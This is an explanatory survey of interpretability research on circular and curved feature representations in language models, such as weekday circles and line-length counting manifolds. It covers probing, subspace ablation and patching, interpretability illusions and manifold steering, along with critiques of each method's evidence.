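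Gupta and colleagues report a simpler check. For each weekday curve they fitted, they looked for the shortest closed route through the seven mean activations, and it always followed calendar order. On an ideal heptagon of radius 1, the calendar route is 6.1 long and the average route is 10.2. This check fits no map to the labels, so it can't overfit them. However, the shortest route would also follow calendar order if the days lay on an open arc, such as a semicircle. Checking that Sunday and Monday are about as close as other neighbouring days would rule that out.

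Giving partial credit to an order that is nearly correct requires a graded score. *A Circular Chatterjee's Correlation Coefficient* (2026) defines a statistic for comparing two cyclic orders and derives its exact mean and variance when the order is random. By this measure, an order with one neighbouring pair of days swapped would be among the best 8 of the 360 cyclic orders, and a random order has a 2.2% chance of being in that group. Twelve months have almost 20 million cyclic orders, so a test would have to use a random sample of them.

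The circle also needs to be compared with a straight line. If the days are numbered from 0 to 6 and placed in order on an ideal flat heptagon, a linear probe predicts their numbers with an R² of 0.66, even though the days don't lie on a line. A moderately good linear fit is therefore not evidence against a circle. The fairest comparison fits both shapes to the same activations and tests them on the same held-out values.

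### Comparing several shapes at once

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turned the choice of shape into a contest. Their method, supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS), has four steps:

1. Choose a shape and calculate the ideal distance between every pair of labels. For a circle, this is the straight-line distance between two points on it.
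2. Find positions that reproduce those distances, using a standard technique called multidimensional scaling.
3. Fit a linear map from activations to those positions, with a small penalty on large weights.
4. Apply the map to held-out activations and compare the resulting distances with the ideal ones.

The comparison in the last step uses a measure called stress:

S = Σ (mapped distance − ideal distance)² / Σ (ideal distance)²

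The sums run over all pairs of held-out points. A perfect fit gives S = 0. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better.

They tested seven shapes on questions about dates, times, durations and historical events. In one task, the model read when three people took a bus and had to name the first. Most of the shapes scored fairly similarly for dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Shape | Score (−log S) |
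|---|---|
| Circle | 2.27 |
| Circle, with distance counted in steps around it | 2.21 |
| Semicircle | 2.15 |
| Straight line | 1.85 |
| Unordered clusters | 0.46 |

A circle fit dates best in nearly every model, while a logarithmic line fit durations best. Tiblias and colleagues warn that the durations in their prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically, which may have produced the logarithmic fit.

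The low score for clusters is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used three dimensions. At most four points can all be equally far apart in three dimensions, so hundreds of separate dates could not be. Seven unordered weekdays would need six dimensions, which is enough for a linear map to fit their means in any order. A fair comparison between a circle and unordered days therefore has to hold out whole days.

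The leading shapes scored so closely that repeated cross-validation often couldn't separate the winner from the next few, so the researchers repeated the comparison on 500 random resamples of the data. This gave a clear winner for every task except one, which had only two labels, one for warm months and one for cold. Resampling makes the average scores more precise, but it adds no new prompts. The researchers also split the data at random instead of holding out whole stretches of the year, so the probe could learn from dates close to those in the test set.

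The shape that scores best may still fit poorly. As a control, Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels. For dates in the same Llama model, the circle's score fell from 1.93 to 1.00. For times of day, it fell only from 1.21 to 0.99 in that model and from 1.04 to 0.98 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Even points scattered at random around a circle of the right size would score about 0.97, if the logarithms are natural. These scores came from the end of the prompt, where the researchers say the method couldn't recover a well-organised shape for times of day. They did find a clear circle earlier in the prompt, at the token for the time itself.

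### Learning the shape from the data

SMDS can test only the shapes that researchers think of. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) presents the Manifold Probe, which learns the shape instead. Researchers must supply the concept's value for each input, such as a song's release date, but they don't have to specify the curve those values follow.

It treats an activation as x = φ(z) + η, where z is the concept's value, φ(z) is a point on the manifold and η is everything else. An ordinary probe tries to predict a fixed function of z, such as the year itself or cos θ. The Manifold Probe searches for the functions that a linear readout can predict best. For each function f, it minimises

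Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f J(f)

The first term is the prediction error, where w holds the readout weights and b is a constant. The second term penalizes large weights, and the third penalizes wiggly functions. Without further conditions, setting f = 0 would make the prediction perfect, so every function must have mean 0 and variance 1. Each new function must also be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

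The smoothness penalty is

J(f) = ∫ f″(z)² dz

where f″ measures how sharply the function bends. A straight line costs nothing. On a circle, cos 2θ costs 16 times as much as cos θ, and cos 3θ costs 81 times as much. The penalty prevents f from jumping up and down between neighbouring values to match accidents in the training data.

Searching over all possible functions may sound difficult, but for fixed penalties the problem has an exact solution. Modell writes f as a weighted sum of simple curves called splines, with weights β. For any choice of β, a standard formula gives the best readout w. Substituting that formula into the objective leaves an equation in β alone:

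Mβ = νΣβ, where M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ_f S and Σ = HᵀH/n

H contains the spline values for the n inputs, and the matrix A turns a list of targets into the readout's predictions. S expresses the smoothness penalty in terms of β. M therefore measures the total penalised error, while Σ measures the variance of f. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, and because the variance is fixed at 1, each eigenvalue ν equals the error of its function. Ordering the functions by increasing eigenvalue therefore ranks them from easiest to hardest to read.

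In practice, Modell chooses the penalties separately for each function. The method alternates between updating w and β, and sets the penalties at each step with a standard statistical criterion.

### From functions to a curve

The second stage finds the direction in activation space that carries each function, by fitting the activations as a linear function of fₖ. Calling the resulting directions uₖ, the estimated manifold is

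φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + u₃f₃(z) + …

For an ideal weekday circle, f₁ and f₂ would be multiples of cos θ and sin θ, and u₁ and u₂ would span the circle's plane.

The direction that represents a concept can differ from the direction that best reads it out. Suppose that an activation has two entries, with one concept along (1, 0) and a second along (0.6, 0.8). Taking the activation's dot product with (1, −0.75) reads out the first concept and cancels the second. If the two concepts vary independently, the second stage still recovers (1, 0) as the first concept's direction. If they had a correlation of 0.5 and each had a variance of 1, it would return (1.3, 0.4). Modell's method assumes independence, which is unlikely to hold exactly for songs because the popularity of genres changes over time. Some of the estimated time manifold may therefore represent genre or style.

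### Time and place in Llama 2-7b

Modell applied the probe to two datasets from *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. One had 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the other had 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Modell ran each name through Llama 2-7b and recorded the activation at the last token, using half of each dataset for fitting and the other half for testing.

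For release dates, the function that was easiest to read was nearly the year itself at every layer, so the Manifold Probe's best score was close to an ordinary linear probe's. The gain came from the extra functions. Modell rotated the top five functions at layer 16 so that each was close to zero over most of the period. The rotated functions roughly separated the decades, with test R² values of 0.44, 0.42, 0.39, 0.37 and 0.34.

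For places, the best function had a higher test R² than either latitude or longitude. Three functions were much easier to read than the rest. After a similar rotation of the top 32 functions, many of them corresponded to individual states.

These results show that the activations contain more than a straight timeline or a flat map. The separation of decades is only approximate, though, because an R² of 0.44 leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. The test works and places also came from years and regions already in the training data. A function might therefore pick out Texas because the model has a smooth map or because it represents "in Texas" as a category. Holding out whole states or decades would help distinguish these possibilities.

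The Manifold Probe has the same problem with seven weekdays, because it looks for smooth functions of whatever coordinate the researcher supplies. If the seven weekday means span six dimensions, it can find readable functions that are smooth in alphabetical order as well as in calendar order. The probe also needs a lot of data, perhaps tens of thousands of examples for the largest models. When fewer are available, Modell recommends reducing the activations with PCA first.

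### Readable coordinates that a model may not use

A model may encode a readable position without using it. Tiblias and colleagues found clear shapes even in models that did no better than chance on the questions. The circle for dates scored 2.86 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 2.27 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, although only the Llama model beat chance. Among the Llama models that beat chance, better-organised shapes tended to go with higher accuracy, but that correlation doesn't establish that the shape produced the answers.

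GPT-2 did no better with its month circle than with its weekday one. It solved 10 of the 144 month problems that Engels and colleagues set, while guessing among the twelve months would solve about 12. The circle might help GPT-2 with some other task, or it might reflect patterns in the training text that the model never uses for calculation.

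## Removing or replacing the whole subspace

To learn whether a coordinate affects a model's answers, researchers have to change it inside the model. They can erase the whole subspace that contains the shape and see whether the model needed the information. They can also replace the coordinates with those of another value and see whether the answer changes to match. Both methods treat the feature group as a unit, so no neighbouring feature remains to carry part of the signal.

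### Writing a new day into the circle

Engels and colleagues ran the replacement experiment on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with the same 49 weekday and 144 month problems to which they had fitted their circular probe. Unlike GPT-2, these models have an ability to interfere with. Mistral solves 31 of the weekday problems and 125 of the month problems, and Llama solves 29 and 143. To make a model treat "Two days from Monday is" as a question about Thursday, they did the following:

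1. Run the prompt and stop at the "Monday" token in one layer.
2. Replace the activation there with its average over all the prompts.
3. Change the two circle coordinates of that average to Thursday's.
4. Run the remaining layers and compare the logits of the old answer, Wednesday, and the new one, Saturday.

Let R be the linear map from an activation to its two circle coordinates, R⁺ the pseudo-inverse that turns coordinates back into an activation, x̄ the average activation, and c = (cos θ′, sin θ′) the new day's point. The activation they write in is

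x_new = x̄ + R⁺(c − Rx̄)

In the running example, this equals μ + r(cos θ′ · u + sin θ′ · v). It contains nothing from the original activation, not even e, which holds everything else the model stores at that position. Engels and colleagues averaged e out because the model may store other copies of the original day outside the circle, and those could interfere with the new one. They took only the label from the Thursday prompt, so a success can't come from other information in that prompt's activation.

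They tried each of the six other days in every weekday problem (294 replacements) and each of the eleven other months in every month problem (1,584 replacements). The score is the average of the old answer's logit minus the new answer's, so a negative score means that the model favors the new answer on average. For comparison, they also replaced the entire activation with the one from a prompt about the new day, replaced only its top five principal components, or set the entire activation to the average.

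In early layers, changing the two circle coordinates worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation. It usually worked better than replacing the five components, perhaps because replacing only those components can leave the old day in the rest of the activation. The effect fades around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

The size of the effect, which is nearly that of replacing the entire activation, is more informative than the switch itself. Suppose a model represented the days by seven unrelated directions, with all the means equally far apart, and a researcher fitted a six-component probe to them in alphabetical order. Writing in Thursday's point would still produce an activation closer to Thursday's mean than to any other day's. But if later layers read the days linearly, the average logit difference would be only a third of what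 replacing the entire activation gives. So a model can switch its answers even when the researcher's order for the days is meaningless, but a nearly full-sized effect suggests that most of the day signal lies in the plane.

### A plane found without labels

The circular probe uses the day labels to choose its plane. Engels and colleagues also tested the plane in Mistral that their SAE search found by clustering decoder directions. They still needed labels to line up the angles within it. But a linear map from one plane to another can only stretch, turn or flip a ring of points, not reorder it, so this version does test calendar order.

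At layer 8, where the SAE was trained, the SAE plane gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted probe. The new answer was typically about seven times as likely as the old one with the SAE plane and 13 times as likely with the probe. The probe has an advantage here because it could be fitted to the labels using any combination of five components.

The ranking reversed when Engels and colleagues applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6 without refitting them. The fitted probe scored 0.029, roughly as expected if the replacement had erased the old day without installing a new one. The SAE plane scored −2.32. They take this as a hint that the SAE had found something closer to the model's own feature. Put another way, the fitted probe had relied partly on details of layer 8. The comparison covers one concept in one model, and only one layer had SAE clusters to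 test.

### Sweeping the angle and the radius

To test how Mistral uses the plane, Engels and colleagues set the activation's position in it to points that no weekday occupies. They kept the same formula but replaced the new day's point with (r cos θ, r sin θ), using 21 radii from 0 to 2 and 100 angles. At layer 5, for several durations, they recorded the model's top answer at each of the 2,100 positions. They conclude from the pattern of answers that the angle encodes the day, which is consistent with a cone whose radius measures intensity.

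The sweep is weaker evidence about order. If the seven day directions were unrelated and the readout were linear, the plane would still divide into seven sectors, one for each day, in whatever order the researcher imposed when fitting the probe. Repeating the sweep with a scrambled order would show how much of the pattern comes from the fitting procedure alone.

### Counting the characters in a line

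Line breaking is a richer case than weekday arithmetic because the character count takes 150 values instead of seven and models learn the task from ordinary text. To predict a break, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to compare the current line's character count with the width of earlier lines and decide whether the next word fits. It predicts breaks reliably by about the third line.

Gurnee and colleagues started from the features of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers. Theirs had 10 million features, ten of which rise and fall smoothly with the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider at higher counts. Two of the ten are active at most counts. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from only these ten features, the average activations for the 150 character counts stayed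 close to the original curve, with slight kinks near the features' own directions.

This is tiling, and the tiles were fairly stable. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the counts into similar ranges, which is evidence against the worry that a larger dictionary will keep dividing a manifold into smaller pieces. Some features did split further, according to line width.

The features also led Gurnee and colleagues to the six-dimensional curve. Their linear probe predicts the count so well that the probe alone would have given them no reason to look for a curve. They had begun with one-dimensional probes and patching, and made little progress. They were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width.

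### Removing and changing the count

The ablation set the activation's coordinates along the top principal components of the 150 average activations to zero in one early layer. The control did the same with an equal number of random directions. Removing the count subspace made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise.

The replacement experiment used a prompt whose last line has 42 characters, with an implied limit of 50. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including its space and full stop, so the line should break. To make the model act as though the count were c, the researchers changed the activation a to

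a_new = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation over all tokens with count c. A model that counted perfectly would keep "aluminum" on the line for any c up to 40 and break the line above that. Varying c did change whether the model broke the line, and changing only the six coordinates in the count subspace was enough.

The experiment had to change the count at two tokens, because the model stores a count at every token and later layers read more than one of these counts. The line ends in "also called". If the researchers had set the count at "called" to 20 and left the count at "also" unchanged, the count would have fallen as the line got longer, which never happens in real text. They therefore set the count at "also" to six less than the count at "called".

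They also made the change in three adjacent layers, because attention heads in the first two layers build the count in stages and later heads might otherwise have restored the original count. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97. Each first-layer head contributes a nearly straight ray, and these rays add up to a curve.

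### How later layers read the count

Gurnee and colleagues also traced how the model uses the count, which makes the ablation result easier to interpret. An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens, and the matches determine where it attends. Certain heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. As a result, these heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

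One such head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, but several heads with different offsets together produce a clear estimate of the characters remaining. This estimate is almost perpendicular to the model's representation of the next word's length, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

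The researchers repeated both interventions on the subspace that represents the number of characters remaining, which has about two dimensions. As before, erasing this subspace mainly damaged line-break prediction, and substituting a different number changed whether the model broke the line.

They also disturbed the count without editing any activations. The counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in records of code changes they sometimes attend to the string "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect, and the strongest were mostly strings used in code. Strings that drew more attention away from the previous line break also tended to lower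 the probability of a new one more. Because the model is processing ordinary text, the objection that the intervention created an activation the model never produces doesn't apply.

### Line breaking in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights aren't public, so other researchers looked for the curve in open-weight models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) measured it in several model families, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.79, and three principal components accounted for 97% of the variance among the averages. GPT-2's representation was much weaker, with an R² of 0.36, and the GPT-2 family predicted only 12% to 20% of the line breaks correctly.

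Readability and skill don't match perfectly, though. The probe for Gemma-3-4B reached only 0.49, although models in its family predicted 64% to 75% of the breaks. The study is correlational, so it can't show which of these models use the curve.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, ran the missing intervention on Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how many characters too early the model broke a line. Erasing the top three components of the count averages at layer 5 raised this error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters on lines 150 characters wide. Setting those components to their average instead of zero had much the same effect. Erasing three random directions had no effect.

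The effect of an ablation depends heavily on which directions are erased. In a second ablation in the same study, Todd and colleagues erased the directions of three probes they had trained, whose outputs trace a helix as the count rises. This had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters but did more damage on longer ones. This is probably because the directions are good for reading the count but carry little of the signal, so erasing them leaves most of it in place. A null result from ablating a probe's directions is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the quantity.

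They then tested whether a neater helix would make the model count better. They trained a small add-on to pull the model's helix coordinates towards an ideal helix, without training on the correct line breaks. The average error over all widths fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training on the task reduced it to 4.6. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Copying 1,024 directions at the same layer recovered about two thirds of the improvement.

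This result is consistent with the ablation, because the ablation removed the count, while the copying replaced a roughly correct count with a slightly cleaner one. The result also means that the training improved the model mostly through changes outside the three supervised dimensions. The improvement isn't specific to the curved shape either. Training the add-on to make the count readable along a single line lowered the error to 7.9, and training it to form a helix in three random dimensions still lowered the error to 10.6.

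The helix may depend partly on the range of character counts. In T-Tech's data, the curve for Llama would complete one turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character width of the lines. Todd and colleagues found that an ideal helix with that period captured 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300, because the curve doesn't make a second turn in those three dimensions. The evidence supports a smooth curve that the model needs for line breaking, but not a repeating helix.

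Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed the count during training. A small transformer learned to predict line breaks in synthetic text of one fixed width, and a one-dimensional curve for the count appeared at about the time the model's predictions became accurate. Erasing the count subspace had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the curve took shape. The untrained model is a useful control because it has the same architecture and receives the same intervention but has not learned the count.

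### When the test measures only a probe

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They studied bracket depth, indentation in Python code, position in a table and the size of numbers. For each one, they found the top three principal components of the average activations and replaced a token's coordinates there with those of a token with a different value. They then measured how much worse a probe did at reading the original value. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, with accuracy for every variable except number size, which uses R²:

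| Variable | Probe's score before | Drop after replacing the three components | Drop after replacing three random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.002 |
| Indentation | 0.93 | 0.49 | −0.001 |
| Table row | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.009 |
| Table column | 0.92 | 0.74 | less than 0.001 |
| Number size | 0.51 | 8.24 | 0.001 |

The contrast with random directions is large, but the experiment doesn't measure what the language model does with the information. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge this and describe the result as showing where the information is concentrated. The components are the directions along which the averages differ most, so replacing them should cause a probe to make errors whether or not any later layer uses them.

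The result also doesn't show that the information forms a manifold. The largest drop came from number size, for which the researchers found no coherent curve. Bracket depth was a cleaner case, with one component accounting for over 90% of the variance among the averages. But in Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, with depth 0 far from the rest, so much of that component may just separate text inside brackets from text outside them.

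### Other concepts in the same subspace

Erasing a subspace removes everything in it, including parts of unrelated concepts. If an unrelated concept's direction has a projection onto the weekday plane that is 0.6 times its length, erasing the plane removes 36% of the direction's squared length. Any damage to the output could then come from weakening the unrelated concept.

Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming that a subspace represents only one concept. They consider the assumption safer for the character count because the count is active on almost every token. Superposition works best for concepts that are rarely active, and weekdays appear in few sentences, so this argument is much weaker for the weekday circle.

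How a new value is written in also matters. The character count formula subtracts the old count's average and adds the new count's, so anything else in the six dimensions stays unchanged. The weekday formula overwrites everything. It shows that the plane is enough to determine the day, but not that the plane carries only the day.

Random directions are a weak control. Three random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions contain, on average, 0.07% of an activation's squared length, so erasing them changes almost nothing. A stricter control would erase directions along which the activations vary just as much but which don't carry the count. The difference that Gurnee and colleagues found between line breaks and other tokens partly serves the same purpose, because a generally disruptive ablation would have damaged both.

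### Dormant pathways

A replacement can also succeed by making the model use a route that it doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal travels through h₃. Unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero.

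Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value for x = 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The patch adds half the difference in h₁ to each of these units, so the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the direction that carries x.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the model's answer as intended. They applied it to the internal units of one MLP block that earlier work had found to be unimportant for the task, and then split the trained direction into a part that the block's output weights read and a part that they ignore. The score is the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that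 each patch removes:

| What they patched | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% |
| Only the part that the output weights read | 13.5% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% |

The trained direction lost most of its effect without its ignored part, although that part does nothing alone. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and recommend splitting directions this way to detect it. They expect the residual stream to be less prone to it. A direction trained there removed 140.7% of the preference, reversing it on average, and still removed 127.5% without its ignored part.

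Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard the results as facts about how networks distribute information, and show that the proposed check can reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the three-unit network, they split h₃ into a part that affects the output through the output weights and a part that doesn't. Patching with only the first part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect.

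That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length one, as ordinary patching along a direction requires, the output reaches 5. But the suspect direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ also passes the rescaled check, and at reduced length it keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ does. Neither form of the check can distinguish the suspect direction from h₃ in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves noted that the roles in the toy example are somewhat artificial, because rotating the hidden units can swap those roles. In GPT-2, the same swap would require mixing the MLP block's units with the residual stream.

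Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching directions in MLP blocks changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. In the original paper, Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a task, so patching one of them matters if it removes nearly half of the model's preference for one name over the other, even if it rarely changes the predicted name.

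### The whole state as a reference

A single direction had a larger effect than the block that contains it, which still needs explaining. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when a researcher splits a state into perpendicular parts and patches each one separately, the effects sum, to a first approximation, to the effect of replacing the entire state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction.

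The three-unit network is linear, so the rule holds exactly there. Patching from x = 1 to x = 5 along h₃ raises the output by 4, and so does patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. Patching along the third direction, perpendicular to both, lowers it by 4. These effects add up to 4, which is the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. The halfway direction appears to have a large effect only because it is patched without the third direction, which normally cancels it.

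Training a direction to have a large effect tends to select such parts. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire state. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the entire state rather than to maximize its own. Across fourteen models, this removed most of the excess over the whole-state effect. They recommend reporting the whole-state effect next to every learned one.

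By this standard, the weekday and character-count experiments do fairly well. Both worked in the residual stream and used principal components rather than directions trained to change the output. Principal components give little weight to a dormant direction because activations hardly vary along it. Engels and colleagues also reported the effect of replacing the entire activation, and replacing only the circle in early layers had nearly as large an effect. The objection is stronger against methods that find a subspace by training it on the model's answers.

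### Maps that can fit any algorithm

All these experiments use linear maps to pick out a subspace. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is risky to use a more flexible map for a curved shape, such as a neural network that converts activations into coordinates and back. The paper studies causal abstraction, a framework in which a researcher proposes an algorithm, maps its internal variables onto a network's activations and checks whether swapping a variable changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts.

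If the map is unrestricted, any network can provably match any algorithm in this way, under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, if different inputs give different activations, a flexible map can recover the input from the activation and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, the map can return whichever activation makes the network produce the answer the algorithm predicts. In that case, the match is due to what the map has learned rather than how the network computes.

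The problem also appears in practice. With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% agreement on the name-completion task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The general proof doesn't cover linear maps, and the maps for the weekday circle and the character count are linear, even though the shapes are curved. The angle is a non-linear function of the activation, but the researchers change it by writing two numbers into a fixed plane.

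Even linear maps need controls, because Sutter and colleagues observed that a trained linear map can sometimes agree with the algorithm more often than the network gets the task right. For a learned, curved coordinate, an obvious control is to repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model. The complexity of the map is also informative, since the maps needed for perfect agreement in the name-completion experiments became simpler as the language models trained.

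## Steering along the curve

Replacing the model's representation of Monday with that of Thursday tests only the endpoint. Steering gradually from one to the other also tests the path between them, because if the days form a circle, the model should pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. Following that path requires changing several features together, so steering a single feature can't do it.

### Pushing one direction on a circle

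Take an activation at 0° on a circle of radius 1, and a feature that points towards 90°. Adding the feature with strength 1 moves the activation from (1, 0) to (1, 1), which is at 45° with a radius of 1.41. Pushing harder turns the activation further, but mostly it makes it longer:

| Strength added | Angle | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27° | 1.12 |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 |
| 2 | 63° | 2.24 |
| 5 | 79° | 5.10 |

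The angle never reaches 90°, because the push doesn't remove the original value. If the radius measures intensity, the model also receives a far stronger signal than any ordinary input produces. The next normalisation step then scales the whole activation down, which weakens everything else stored at that position.

Steering an activation at 0° with a feature that points towards 180° fails in another way. The activation shrinks to zero, where it has no angle, and then its angle flips to 180°. On an ideal circle of months, January and July are opposite each other, so steering in a straight line from one to the other never passes through spring or autumn.

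Linear steering towards a target value is gentler, because it takes the old value away as it adds the new one. The activation can't overshoot, but it still cuts through the inside of the circle. From Monday to Thursday, the two routes compare like this:

| Share of the route covered | Straight: angle | Straight: radius | Curved: angle | Curved: radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0° | 1.00 |
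| 1/4 | 12° | 0.54 | 39° | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 77° | 0.22 | 77° | 1.00 |
| 3/4 | 143° | 0.54 | 116° | 1.00 |
| 1 | 154° | 1.00 | 154° | 1.00 |

On the straight line, the activation makes 131° of its 154° turn in the middle half, where it is short. Suppose a later layer scores each day by projecting the activation onto that day's direction. Halfway along the curve, Tuesday and Wednesday each score 0.90, while Monday and Thursday each score 0.22, a lead of 0.68. Halfway along the straight line, Tuesday and Wednesday lead by only 0.15, so a small influence from the rest of the activation could determine the answer.

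The difference between steering along the curve and steering straight depends on how far apart the two days are. The midpoint of the straight route has a radius of 0.62 for days two steps apart and 0.90 for neighbours, so steering from Monday to Tuesday would show little difference between the two methods.

### One curve for activations, another for outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B, using arithmetic questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the last token's activation in layer 28 of 32 over all questions with the same correct answer. For example, "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both go into the average for Wednesday. Their weekday curve therefore represents the day the model is about to name, whereas Engels and colleagues had changed the day in the question.

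The researchers reduced the activations to 64 principal components and joined the centroids with a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that passes through every centroid. For weekdays and months, the spline closes into a loop, and a centroid's coordinate is its angle in the first two components. The order of the days on the loop therefore came from the activations, whereas the researchers supplied the order for letters and ages.

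They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For a weekday question, they summarised the output as eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. Ordinary distance between two such lists treats a rise from 0 to 0.01 the same as a rise from 0.50 to 0.51, although the first makes an impossible answer possible and the second changes almost nothing. The researchers therefore took the square root of every probability (the Hellinger map) and measured distance as

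d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

This distance is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs that share no possible answer. The rise from 0 to 0.01 now moves a coordinate by 0.10, and the rise from 0.50 to 0.51 moves it by 0.007. The squares of the new coordinates add up to 1, so every output lies on a sphere. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the second spline to stay on the sphere, so squaring the coordinates of any point on it gives valid probabilities.

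The average outputs for the seven days also form a loop in calendar order, because the model gives a little probability to the days next to its answer. Suppose it gives 90% to the right day and 5% to each neighbour. The distance from Monday's output is then 0.76 to Tuesday's, 0.97 to Wednesday's and 1 to Thursday's. If the model were always certain, every pair of outputs would be at a distance of 1, and the distances would not show the order of the days.

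For weekdays, distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances between activations correlated with those output distances at only 0.89. I put little weight on the 0.99 alone, since two curves that visit the same days in the same order, in roughly even steps, have nearly proportional distances whatever their shapes. The same would be true of curves through seven unrelated categories. The 0.89 is more informative about shape. On a perfectly flat circle, straight-line distance would correlate with distance along the circle at about 0.98, so the real loop probably bends out of its plane or has uneven gaps.

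### Following the two routes

The two kinds of steering differ only in what they interpolate:

linear steering: x(t) = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

manifold steering: x(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

Here t runs from 0 to 1, x₀ and x₁ are the start and target centroids, and u₀ and u₁ are their intrinsic coordinates. The fitted spline s maps a coordinate to an activation.

Wurgaft and colleagues steered between all 42 ordered pairs of days. At 50 points on each route, they wrote the activation into 16 prompts and averaged the resulting probabilities. Manifold steering moved the probability steadily from one day to the next, while linear steering made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. In at least one of the four tasks, linear steering also made unrelated tokens together more likely than any single answer near the middle of some routes.

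Those jumps are another sign that the centroids spread over more than two dimensions. Seven perpendicular directions, one for each day, would produce them, because the point halfway between Monday and Thursday would score 0.5 on each of those two days and 0 on the others. A flat circle wouldn't obviously do so, because Tuesday and Wednesday should still score slightly higher than the other days at the midpoint.

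The orderly sequence under manifold steering partly follows from the method. The spline passes exactly through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, and steering to Wednesday's centroid should make the model answer "Wednesday" whether or not the days form a circle. If the days were seven unrelated categories, a spline through them in alphabetical order would produce an equally orderly sequence. The weekday result avoids this problem because the order came from the first two principal components, but the results for letters and ages do not.

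A useful control would go in straight lines from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. On the ideal heptagon, this route never comes closer to the centre than 0.90. If this route worked as well as the spline, the benefit would come from visiting the days in between, and the exact curvature would matter little.

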